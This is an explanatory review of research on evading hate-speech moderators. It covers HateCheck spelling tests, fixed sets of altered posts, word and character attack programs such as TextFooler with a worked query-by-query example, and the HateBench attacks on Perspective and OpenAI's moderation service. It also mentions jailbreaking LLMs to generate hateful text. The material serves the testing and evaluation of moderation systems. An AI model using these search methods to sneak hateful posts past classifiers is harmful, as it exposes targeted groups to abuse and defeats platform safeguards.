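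The researchers also trained nine open models on labelled posts, mostly from social media. Several then did worse on Mandarin, where the F1 of Google's Gemma fell from 0.77 to 0.65. They suspect that the training posts contained too few disguised spellings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma improved by a similar amount on Singlish, which also has spelling tests.

To get more natural sentences, Ng and colleagues had a language model write a second set of cases, which were longer and more colloquial. In Indonesian, o3's F1 fell from 0.89 on the original cases to 0.82 on the new ones. But annotators approved only 72% of a sample of the new Indonesian cases, so faulty cases may explain some of the drop.

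The most recent HateCheck scores are close to perfect. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna, both OpenAI LLMs. A macro-F1 of 0.976 on these 3,728 cases means between 75 and 80 errors. Even if every error was a missed misspelling, GPT-6 Sol still caught about 90% of the 760 misspelt cases. But 75 errors would also be enough to fail more than half of the swapped-letter test, so the separate test scores are needed to rule out a serious problem with one kind of misspelling.

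GPT-6 Sol did much worse on real posts, with a macro-F1 of 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter and 0.776 on posts from Twitter and Gab. Disagreements about labels may explain part of the difference. For the Twitter and Gab posts, Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow a definition of hate speech from another dataset because the original annotation instructions were unpublished. Misspelling is also still a problem on real posts for at least some models. Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study of Twitter found that models misclassified tweets whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

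### Why a pass proves little

Röttger and colleagues wrote that good performance on one of their HateCheck tests shows only that a moderator lacks a particular weakness, and they listed exaggerated claims based on HateCheck scores as a misuse. They recommended using the suite to supplement testing on real posts that developers have held back from training.

The cases are also easier than many real posts. They average about nine words and can be understood without a surrounding conversation or image. Each spelling test makes only one kind of change. In all five published examples, the altered word is an ordinary word or an insult, and the group's name is spelled normally. A moderator that passes may still miss a post that disguises the group's name or combines leetspeak with added spaces.

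A model can also score higher if it has seen the cases, or similar material, in training. The cases have been on GitHub for years, so newer models may have seen them, and Paschalides and colleagues say they can't rule this out for the models they tested. The same researchers trained DistilBERT, a small older model, on other sentences people had written to challenge classifiers, and it scored 0.845 on HateCheck. It scored 0.273 and 0.334 when they trained it on the two sets of real posts instead.

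The overall score also depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. Misspelt sentences make up about 30% of HateCheck's hateful cases, and each of the seven groups appears equally often in the templates, regardless of what people post on any platform. In the 2020 results, Perspective API caught 89.5% of the hateful cases. It would have caught about 94% if only 3% of them had been misspelt, and closer to 68% if every poster had used leetspeak. On a platform, posters decide how common each misspelling is, and those who notice that one evades detection have a reason to keep using it.

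## Fixed sets of altered posts

Researchers wrote HateCheck's sentences, but they can also test for evasion using posts that users wrote. They run a moderator on a labelled dataset, take the hateful posts it catches, change them all by a rule chosen in advance, and run the moderator again to see how far recall falls. On our imaginary platform, the rule might be to swap two letters in every long word.

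The advantage over HateCheck's constructed cases is that every altered post comes with its own original. If a moderator catches a user's post and then misses the same post with two letters swapped, the swap is almost certainly the cause. (An LLM can give different answers to the same text, so a careful tester would also run the original twice.)

The disadvantage is that a program applies the rule regardless of what the post means, and often nobody reads the result. Starting only from caught posts also slightly exaggerates the drop in detection, because the test leaves out missed posts that would be caught after the change. Researchers can avoid this by altering all the hateful posts.

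### Nine phrases on Perspective API

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine phrases, mostly political insults such as "It's stupid and wrong", from Perspective's demonstration page. They put a dot inside the insulting word, doubled or swapped letters, or spaced the letters out. These changes lowered the phrases' toxicity scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

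The researchers tried different changes to each phrase until the score dropped, so this wasn't a fixed test. They also observed that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes, so a rule chosen in advance would probably have produced a smaller drop.

A year later, in *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) used the altered phrases as a fixed test of an updated version of Perspective. The phrases' average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72, and only one still scored below 0.5. But when the researchers deleted the spaces from the nine original phrases and added the word "love", every phrase scored 0.37 or less. Rerunning the old phrases showed that Google had improved Perspective's handling of those misspellings, but couldn't show that a different change would still work.

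*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since 2017. But the paper's own tests use negated insults such as "not stupid", which Hosseini and colleagues had found Perspective scored as toxic despite the negation. The paper is therefore weak evidence about whether Perspective handles misspellings better.

### Six changes to seven classifiers

In their much larger main experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier papers and applied six changes to every hateful post in each test set. Two classifiers took short runs of characters as input and were trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The other five took whole words as input and were each trained on one of three Twitter datasets.

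The table gives F1 on hateful posts for three of the seven classifiers. The first is logistic regression, a simple character-based classifier. CNN+GRU and LSTM are word-based neural networks older than today's LLMs, both trained on the same roughly 16,000 tweets. The first number in each cell is the score on altered posts, and the second is the score after the researchers retrained the classifier with altered copies of its training posts.

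| Change | Character-based (0.75 on original posts) | CNN+GRU (0.76) | LSTM (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner letters of a word swapped | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.27, then 0.67 | 0.40, then 0.66 |
| Leetspeak (digits only) | 0.61, then 0.74 | 0.09, then 0.77 | 0.19, then 0.71 |
| A space added inside words | 0.75, then 0.71 | 0.43, then 0.66 | 0.42, then 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54, then 0.75 | 0.00, then 0.00 | 0.00, then 0.02 |
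| 10 to 50 common words added at the end | 0.48, then 0.68 | 0.64, then 0.75 | 0.27, then 0.68 |
| 10 to 50 words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47, then 0.67 | 0.50, then 0.74 | 0.15, then 0.69 |

F1 isn't recall, but here one can work out how recall changed. The researchers altered only the hateful posts, so each classifier's false positives stayed the same until they retrained it. If F₁ is the score before the change and F₂ the score after it, then

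share of catches kept = [F₂ / (2 − F₂)] / [F₁ / (2 − F₁)]

When letters in the posts were swapped, the character-based classifier caught about 71% as many hateful posts as before, the LSTM 46% and the CNN+GRU 25%. The character-based classifier probably did better because a misspelt word keeps many of its short runs of letters. A classifier that reads whole words usually treats the misspelt word as unknown.

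Retraining worked better against predictable alterations than against random ones. Gröndahl and colleagues expected it to work well against their leetspeak, which was deterministic, always replacing a given letter with the same digit. After retraining, six of the seven classifiers came within 0.02 of their original F1 or exceeded it. The letter swaps were random, so a long word could be misspelt in many ways, and all seven classifiers remained between 0.04 and 0.09 below their original scores after retraining.

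A predictable rule is easy to train against only if the classifier can still recognise something in the altered text. Removing every space is as predictable as leetspeak, but retraining didn't help the word-based classifiers at all, because they treat a whole post without spaces as one unknown word. The two character-based classifiers recovered completely after retraining.

A high score after retraining on a deterministic rule is also weak evidence of robustness, because it shows that the classifier has learned one substitution table, and a poster can use a different one.

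Gröndahl and colleagues did not test whether people could read the altered posts. They relied on earlier research into how people read jumbled letters and leetspeak, and acknowledged that removing spaces makes a post noticeably harder to read. Some of the changes would also be odd for a poster to make. The tweets averaged about 20 words, so adding 10 to 50 random words would often more than double their length.

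### Chinese sound-alikes and emoji

The more recent experiments on Chinese use LLMs. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered 4,582 sentences from Chinese forums, about half of them offensive (a broader category than hateful). As in the Mandarin version of HateCheck, they replaced characters with others that sound the same. A program did this by looking up words in a dictionary, changing 30% of the characters in each sentence. A second program replaced words with emoji at the same rate. They chose 30% because higher rates made sentences hard to understand and lower ones changed too little.

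They altered the harmless sentences too, so a model couldn't do well just by flagging anything that looked disguised. These are GPT-4o's macro-F1 scores, with the instructions in Chinese and in English:

| Instructions | Original sentences | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| English | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.621 |

Emoji lowered GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.04 when the instructions were in Chinese and by 0.14 when they were in English. A drop measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how emoji affect an LLM moderator that uses another. Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether GPT-4o missed more offensive sentences or wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

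The programs may have made the test too easy, because they didn't specifically target the insulting words. In one published emoji example, the most offensive words were unchanged, and GPT-4o correctly flagged the sentence. A person trying to avoid a filter would presumably disguise those words first. In other examples, GPT-4o labeled a sentence offensive but misinterpreted its meaning, so it may sometimes have been right by chance.

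Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, objected that rules like these produce simpler and more predictable substitutions than people do. For their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, they collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Each contains a sound-alike replacement made by the commenter rather than a program, but only half are offensive. In the harmless comments, the replacements are mostly wordplay or typing errors.

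The LLMs rarely flagged harmless comments but missed many offensive ones, even though they had been told to expect sound-alikes. GPT-4o's precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.44. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1, at 0.67, with a recall of 0.54. Replacing one Chinese character with another was the hardest disguise to detect. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had an F1 of 0.59 on comments disguised this way, compared with 0.84 on those where the poster had used Latin letters.

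Asking models to reason step by step before answering worsened their performance. GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.44 to 0.37. One comment literally describes a building sheltered from the wind but sounds like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o analysed the literal meaning and called the comment harmless.

These results don't measure a drop in recall, because the comments have no undisguised versions. GPT-4o might have missed some of them even in plain wording. The lack of undisguised versions also undermines Guo and colleagues' conclusion that giving the models a pinyin version of each comment along with the text recovered much of the lost accuracy. With the pinyin, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive comments, but nobody knows how many it had missed because of the disguises.

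GPT-4o's errors on PCR-ToxiCN imply a macro-F1 of about 0.68, a little below its 0.73 on Xiao and colleagues' sound-alikes. This gap is poor evidence on whether real disguises are harder than rule-made ones, because the two datasets differ in their posts, instructions and proportion of disguised insults. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also much older than LLMs such as GPT-6 Sol, so their scores may not reflect how well current moderators perform.

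### Look-alike and invisible characters

Aggarwal and Vishwakarma (2024), in *Exposing the Achilles' heel of textual hate speech classifiers*, replaced letters in posts with look-alikes and inserted invisible characters. They tested several classifiers trained on two hate speech datasets. The altered posts look nearly the same as the originals, so there is little doubt that readers still understand them.

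*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of one classifier based on ALBERT (a small relative of BERT) fell from 91.8% to 13.1% after posts were altered. The second figure comes from a test set that combines altered versions of the posts the classifier originally got right with unaltered copies of those it got wrong. The changes therefore reversed about 86% of its correct verdicts.

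The 13.1% figure still isn't a drop in recall, because accuracy counts harmless posts as well as hateful ones. It may also not reflect a fixed rule. Aggarwal and Vishwakarma used black-box access, which lets a tester apply the same changes to every post or use the classifier's outputs to choose which letters to change. If they did the latter, a fixed rule would probably have lowered accuracy less.

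The effect of invisible characters also depends on how the system cleans up text before passing it to the model. *Fall of Giants* (2021) explains that they have no effect if the system discards characters it doesn't recognise. If the system replaces each one with a placeholder, the model receives a noisy version of the post. A platform that strips these characters could therefore be safe from an attack that works on the same model in a laboratory.

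### Commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024: Perspective API and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They studied linguistic variation, mostly in meaning, such as implied hate and slurs that a group has reclaimed. They ran the services on four existing datasets without disguising any posts.

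Implicit hate was the main weakness. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate written by a language model, compared with 21% in Civil Comments, where the hate is more explicit. Amazon's service missed 52% in ToxiGen and 8% in Civil Comments.

The researchers then read a sample of the misses and classified the likely causes. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, unfamiliar names for the target group accounted for 8% to 15%, and spelling variations accounted for at most 3%. Hartmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the services have less trouble with spelling variations.

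The figures don't support that conclusion unless the datasets contain many unusual spellings. Suppose that 1% of hateful posts are misspelt and a service misses all of them, along with half of the rest. Misspelt posts then make up only about 2% of its misses, even though the service can't handle misspelling.

Hartmann and colleagues ran one test on altered sentences, but its purpose was to measure bias. They replaced the name of a minority group with that of a majority group and compared the scores. Sentences naming minorities generally scored as more hateful, especially those naming LGBTQIA+ people. The services' reliance on group names may help explain why they missed posts that used unfamiliar ones.

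### How the choice of rules affects the result

Like other static tests, a fixed set of altered posts is good for comparing two versions of a moderator. It is less reliable for choosing between different moderators, because which one does better may depend on how the posts were altered. Gröndahl and colleagues write that CNN+GRU withstood every change better than the LSTM trained on the same tweets, but in their scores the LSTM withstood swapped letters and leetspeak better.

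Suppose posters use only two disguises, swapping letters and adding common words. By the formula above, the LSTM keeps 46% of its catches when posters swap letters and 29% when they add words, while CNN+GRU keeps 25% and 77%, respectively. The LSTM therefore keeps a larger share overall only if more than about 70% of disguised posts use swapped letters. A platform can't determine from this test whether its users swap letters that often.

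As with HateCheck, an overall score depends on how common each disguise is, and posters can change the mix by favouring whichever disguises work. When posters adapt, the lowest recall under any readable change in the set is a better guide than the average. It may still be too optimistic, because the set won't contain every change they could think of.

Separate averages for each rule also don't show how much a poster gains by trying several. Suppose a moderator misses 20% of posts under each of three rules. Someone who tries all three will succeed with 20% of posts if the moderator misses the same posts every time, but with 60% if it misses no post twice. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by recording the verdict on every version of every post.

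## Word and character attacks that search for a miss

Running several fixed rules on every post is a small search for a version the moderator misses. Attack programs try many more versions and use the moderator's scores to decide what to try next. Researchers developed the best-known programs mainly on film reviews, news and spam, and other researchers later ran them on hate speech.

### Evasion as a search problem

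Let s(x) be the moderator's score for a post x, and let t be the threshold for flagging. An attack looks for another text, x′, such that

s(x) ≥ t,  s(x′) < t  and  Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

The first condition is that the moderator catches the original post. As Chai and colleagues point out, nobody has a reason to alter a post that already gets through. The second is that the moderator misses the altered version. The third is that the two texts are close enough in meaning, where Sim measures their closeness and ε is the minimum the tester accepts. Without this minimum, replacing any hateful post with "Nice weather today" would count as a successful attack.

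Attacks often have further constraints. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort these constraints into four kinds, which require the new text to keep the original's meaning, be as grammatical as the original, stay within a limit on how many characters differ, or not look altered. A realistic test would also limit the number of queries.

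The constraints that apply depend on the evader. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated PDF and don't care that someone has altered it to get past a filter. Similarly, a poster's like-minded readers will forgive "tunrips". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that altered text is no real threat if readers suspect a computer wrote it. That standard is reasonable for a fake news story, which has to convince strangers, but seems too strict for an insult that readers only have to understand.

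### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. It needs the moderator's score for each text it submits. Suppose it starts from "All cyclists are hopeless turnips" and the threshold is 0.5. These are its queries, with invented scores:

| Query | Text submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
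| 1 | All cyclists are hopeless turnips | 0.92 |
| 2 | cyclists are hopeless turnips | 0.91 |
| 3 | All are hopeless turnips | 0.74 |
| 4 | All cyclists hopeless turnips | 0.90 |
| 5 | All cyclists are turnips | 0.86 |
| 6 | All cyclists are hopeless | 0.37 |
| 7 | All cyclists are hopeless radishes | 0.61 |
| 8 | All cyclists are hopeless swedes | 0.66 |
| 9 | All cyclists are hopeless parsnips | 0.57 |
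| 10 | All bicyclists are hopeless parsnips | 0.54 |
| 11 | All riders are hopeless parsnips | 0.41 |
| 12 | All bikers are hopeless parsnips | 0.46 |

The first query gives the starting score. In queries 2 to 6, the program removes one word at a time and ranks the words by how far the score drops. Removing "turnips" lowers it by 0.55, "cyclists" by 0.18 and "hopeless" by 0.06. If removing a word changes the verdict, as it does for "turnips", the program adds the rise in the score for "harmless", which doubles the drop when the two scores add up to 1. The program then sets aside very common words such as "all" and "are", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

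The program begins with the top-ranked word, "turnips", and looks for substitutes using word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a similarity to "turnips" above 0.7. Suppose it finds "radishes", "swedes", "parsnips", "roots" and "pickled". A grammar filter removes "pickled", which is a different part of speech. A separate model, a sentence encoder, then turns each whole sentence into a vector and compares it with the original's. The sentence with "roots" is rejected because its similarity is below the floor ε. The program submits the other three sentences to the moderator.

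All three still score above 0.5, so the program keeps the lowest-scoring one, with "parsnips", and moves on to "cyclists". Suppose three substitutes for that word pass both filters, and two of the new sentences score below 0.5. The program picks the one that the encoder rates closer to the original, the sentence with "bikers", then stops and records a success after 12 queries. If it had run out of words first, it would have recorded a failure.

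The total of 12 follows Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, in which the program queries only the sentences that pass the similarity floor. Their prose reads as if the program queries every sentence that passes the grammar filter, which would add one query for "roots". In the pseudocode, the program also compares each new sentence with the previous version, not with the original as the prose describes, so several small changes could add up to a bigger one than the floor is meant to allow.

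Real attacks take more queries than this example. On film reviews averaging 20 words, about the length of a tweet, TextFooler needed an average of 123 to 166 queries, depending on the model. On reviews averaging 215 words, it needed an average of 524 to 1,134.

### DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and HotFlip

DeepWordBug changes letters instead of whole words. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways to rank words, such as replacing each one with an "unknown word" marker and recording the drop in score. The program then misspells the top-ranked words, with one small change to each, until it reaches a limit on the total number of changes. It doesn't check the classifier's verdict after each change, which saves queries but can misspell more words than necessary.

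*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character and word changes. Its black-box version first scores each sentence separately to find the ones that matter most, then ranks the words in them by how much deleting each one changes the score. For each word it tries five changes: adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the whole word with a similar one. It keeps whichever lowers the score most and stops when the classification changes or the text's similarity to the original falls below the set minimum.

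PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. According to *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it prioritizes words by multiplying the moderator's reliance on each word by the largest change that any of its substitutes causes. PWWS therefore has to test synonyms before it can decide the order in which to replace words, which is probably why it needed about 460 to 500 queries per text in the *HATEBENCH* tests, compared with 210 to 330 for TextFooler.

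HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2018) needs white-box access to calculate gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input value changes. It uses them to estimate the effect of replacing one letter with another, so it can compare many replacements without submitting each one. These estimates are reliable only for small changes to the input, and replacing a letter or word may be a large change. When Gao and colleagues used gradients to choose which words to misspell, a word-based model lost about a fifth of its accuracy, compared with about two-thirds when they used their best black-box ranking.

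### The original results

The success rates published with these programs are out of date. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. DeepWordBug cut accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-based neural network and 48% for a character-based one across eight datasets. Neither paper tested hate speech or an LLM moderator working from a written policy. The word-based network also treated every misspelling as the same unknown word, which current models don't do.

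A more lasting result is that searching for the words that matter makes an attack much stronger. When Jin and colleagues switched off TextFooler's ranking step, so that it changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap when they misspelled randomly chosen words, which lowered the word-based network's accuracy by only about 7% on average. A fixed rule that alters words at random can therefore make a moderator look much more robust than it is against someone who knows which words matter.

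Some of these attacks had loose limits, however. Gao and colleagues let DeepWordBug make up to 30 changes per text, even in news items that averaged 41 words, so it could misspell most of an item. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, warns that too many misspellings can irreversibly change a text's meaning.

### When a miss is the right decision

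In the worked example, TextFooler produces "All bikers are hopeless parsnips". This sentence no longer contains the forbidden insult, and many readers would take "bikers" to mean motorcyclists. The moderator was right to leave it up, but the test would count that decision as a miss.

This also happens with real attacks. One of Chai and colleagues' examples of a successful attack replaces a sexist insult with "knuckleheads", although they argue that evaders avoid changes that lose the meaning. The classifier's new label, "non-hate", may be correct. Jin and colleagues list a related problem among TextFooler's errors. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive, but it can reverse the answer in a task that depends on exactly who a sentence describes, such as hate speech detection.

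Automatic similarity scores are supposed to prevent such changes. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But many word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. Li and colleagues found that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some sets of word vectors. Sentence encoders can also miss changes in meaning. They will usually give a high score to two long sentences that differ only in the name of the group under attack.

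The success rate also depends heavily on how high the floor is set. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's floors until people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning, and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the stricter floor on word similarity brought the rate back to 52.9%, so that floor accounted for most of the fall.

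Different floors can reverse a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's looser floors had given it higher reported success rates than GeneticAttack, an earlier program that keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones. With the same strict floors, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), but it took about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler.

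The 10.6% also covers only what one search found by swapping single words. A determined person can rewrite the whole sentence, so the figure doesn't measure what share of reviews that person could alter successfully.

### Asking people what the altered texts mean

Human checks of TextFooler have produced quite different results. Jin and colleagues had two people judge each text. On film reviews, people's labels for the original and altered versions matched 92% of the time, and they rated the versions' similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the average answer was 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure". They suspect that people call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

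Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about film and business reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine word attacks including TextFooler and PWWS. Each participant first labelled a mix of five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, with no review appearing in both versions. Participants labelled 88.8% of the originals correctly but only 71.9% of the altered reviews, so the alterations probably account for about 17 percentage points of the paper's headline 28% error rate.

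People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly different from the rate for the originals, and 74.8% of PWWS's. For two other attacks, which use a language model to fill in a word that fits the context but may still reverse the sentence's meaning, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing.

When participants rated how well the altered texts kept the meaning of the originals, even TextFooler's scored only 2.47 out of 4. TextFooler thus seems to preserve a review's sentiment better than its content. This makes the results harder to apply to hate speech. A review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, while a hateful post may depend on one insult and the name of one group, which are the words an attack is most likely to replace.

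Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. This matters less for posts whose readers don't mind odd wording. But the attacked texts were harder to understand, which would matter to anyone trying to evade moderation. Their clarity averaged 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

### Leaving the names of groups unchanged

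Shen and colleagues checked for the same problem in hate speech. They ran several attack programs on 120 hateful texts written by language models. Three moderators had caught all of the original texts: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service, and TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets. For each program and moderator, three of the researchers judged a sample of up to 30 altered texts, asking whether each was still hateful and still attacked the same group.

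Between 71% and 100% of the texts from the four word and character attacks passed, depending on the program and the moderator. Only 35% to 44% passed when a small language model paraphrased the whole text. The encoder's similarity scores were a poor guide to the smaller differences among the four attacks. For all three moderators, PWWS's texts had higher similarity scores than DeepWordBug's but remained hateful less often. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but this pattern would be expected if misspelling an insult lowers its similarity score while readers still recognise it easily.

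The main reason texts stopped being hateful was that the programs had replaced words naming identity groups. Shen and colleagues therefore reran TextFooler without letting it change those words. Its success rate against TweetHate fell slightly, from 97.5% to 95.2%, while the share of its texts that were still hateful rose from 86% to 100%. A more useful measure multiplies the two:

share of posts that really evade = attack success rate × share of misses that are still hateful

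By this measure, the unrestricted attack evaded TweetHate with about 84% of posts and the restricted one with about 95%. The restriction made the attack look weaker, but it probably made it more effective. (With so few texts in each sample, the size of the difference is uncertain.)

An attack that can't change the group's name can still replace the insult. It could produce "All cyclists are hopeless parsnips", which keeps the group's name but loses the slur, so people still have to read the results to check whether they are still hateful.

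### From a program's search to a poster's

Once people have confirmed that an altered text is still hateful, a successful attack proves that the moderator misses a hateful text similar to one it catches. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a miss, because it might have succeeded with more queries, as GeneticAttack's did, or with a different list of synonyms.

Text altered to fool one moderator may not fool another. Jin and colleagues tested two other models on long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, and the models still classified 84% and 85% of them correctly. DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred much better. Texts altered to fool one word-based network lowered the accuracy of similar networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, probably because a misspelling missing from one network's vocabulary is usually missing from the others' too.

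Most posters couldn't run TextFooler's search by hand, because they don't see the classifier's scores. In the worked example, the platform would block every version in queries 1 to 10 except the one without "turnips". A poster would learn that "turnips" matters, but not that "cyclists" matters more than "hopeless". After 12 submissions, the version that stayed up would be useless to someone who wanted to insult cyclists.

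## Attacks tuned against moderation services in use

Unlike most platforms, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service return scores to any outsider with a developer's access key. Someone who knows which service a site uses can privately test wordings on that service and post only the one that passes. Shen and colleagues measured how well this works in their HateBench study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In September 2026, a team at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany published a replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, which confirmed that the attacks usually succeed but also found a flaw in how the original study chose its texts.

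### The texts and the moderators

Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could automate a hate campaign, with one program writing posts and another altering them until they pass moderation. They cite GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a message board known for racism. Bots running it published 15,000 posts in a day, about a tenth of all posts on the platform.

To build their collection, the researchers asked six LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups. They asked both directly and with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Two of the researchers labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. Excluding refusals, the collection has 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. More than 90% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models.

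Eight moderators scored between 0.73 and 0.86 on macro-F1. TweetHate did best (0.864), followed by OpenAI's service (0.852), and Perspective came fourth (0.821). Perspective scored only 0.62 on GPT-4's texts, compared with 0.88 on GPT-3.5's, and Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that this was because it flagged too many harmless texts. It correctly classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, and a macro-F1 of 0.62 then implies that it caught about 98% of the hateful ones. GPT-4 had used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, so the swearing probably caused the false alarms. Shen and colleagues instead took such drops as a sign that moderators struggle to identify hate written by newer LLMs.

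### Success rates and human checks

The table gives the success rates of the five attacks that Shen and colleagues ran on 120 of the hateful texts, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI's service | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% (126) | 72.8% (100) | 75.8% (82) |
| TextBugger | 84.9% (194) | 83.3% (137) | 78.3% (131) |
| PWWS | 93.3% (504) | 90.3% (456) | 88.3% (457) |
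| TextFooler | 96.6% (329) | 97.4% (222) | 97.5% (207) |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% (19) | 93.9% (11) | 83.3% (17) |

TextFooler, the paper's strongest attack, had a success rate of 0.966 on Perspective alone and averaged 0.972 across the three moderators.

If only altered texts that people still judged equally hateful count as successes, TextFooler's success rate on Perspective falls from 96.6% to about 71%, or to about 81% if the program may not change the names of groups. The paraphrase attack's rate falls much further, from 93.9% to about 42% on OpenAI's service and from 82.4% to about 29% on Perspective. These estimates are rough because the samples may be small. The share of paraphrases still hateful on Perspective, 34.8%, is what 8 texts out of 23 would give.

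Both studies also used only one of the several scores that each commercial service returns, which for OpenAI's service was the "hate" score. In its guide to the service, OpenAI classes hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment, which has a separate score. If TextFooler replaces the name of a group with a vaguer word, the hate score may fall below the threshold while the harassment score stays high. A site that blocks both categories would still block that post, but the studies would count the attack as successful.

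### The threshold mismatch and a fresh sample

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that the original study had applied two different thresholds to OpenAI's service. When Shen and colleagues chose the 120 texts, they counted a text as caught if its hate score reached 0.055. When they judged the altered versions, they counted a text as missed if it scored below 0.37. An unaltered text scoring 0.2 would therefore count as caught at the first step and missed at the second. Six of the 120 texts (5%) counted as missed without any alteration.

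The attack program seems to have skipped these six texts instead of counting them as successes, so they probably didn't inflate the published rates directly. All five rates for OpenAI's service match a whole number of successes out of 114 (72.8% is 83 of 114, for example), and most don't match any whole number out of 120.

The replicators then drew a fresh sample of 120 texts, using the same thresholds for choosing texts and for judging attacks. On average, success rates were about six percentage points lower than when they reran the attacks on the original texts. TextFooler's rate on Perspective, for instance, fell from 96.6% to 88.3%. (The paper attributes the six-point average to OpenAI's service and TweetHate, but it matches the published rates for Perspective and TweetHate. On OpenAI's service, the drop was only about two points.)

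The replicators think the mismatch probably made the original texts too easy to disguise. But Shen and colleagues used consistent thresholds for Perspective and TweetHate, so the mismatch could have affected those two moderators only indirectly. A higher threshold on OpenAI's service limits the sample to more blatant texts, and Perspective and TweetHate probably give those texts higher scores too.

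The drop could also be partly chance, as the replicators acknowledge. With 120 texts in each sample, the difference between two success rates of around 85% has a margin of error of about nine points. Their significance test gave p = 0.0012, but it treated 12 combinations of attack and moderator as independent results. All 12 used the same two sets of texts, so if the fresh sample happened to contain harder texts, most of the rates would fall together. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed between the samples (rank correlation 0.92).

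For a third sample, the replicators generated new texts with nine LLMs. GPT-4 no longer produced any hateful texts, and neither did two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts, so people can still find a model that writes hateful posts. Success rates on 120 of the new texts differed from the original ones by an average of 4.7 points on Perspective and 3.8 on TweetHate, with some higher and some lower. The labels in this sample are less reliable because an LLM assigned nearly all of them. Its labels matched human labels on 87.6% of the 900 texts that the replicators checked, and its most common error was labelling a harmless text hateful.

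The choice of threshold also affects scores on unaltered texts. In the replication, the recall of Detoxify Unbiased, an open model, rose from 76% to 92% on the original collection. The replicators describe the model as updated, but they also set each moderator's threshold to maximize its F1 on the texts they were testing, which alone could explain the rise.

### OpenAI's older and newer models

OpenAI has deprecated the model that Shen and colleagues attacked, so the replicators attacked its successor. The newer model is based on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. The table compares the attack success rates on the two models. The first two columns of figures are for the original sample.

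| Attack | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
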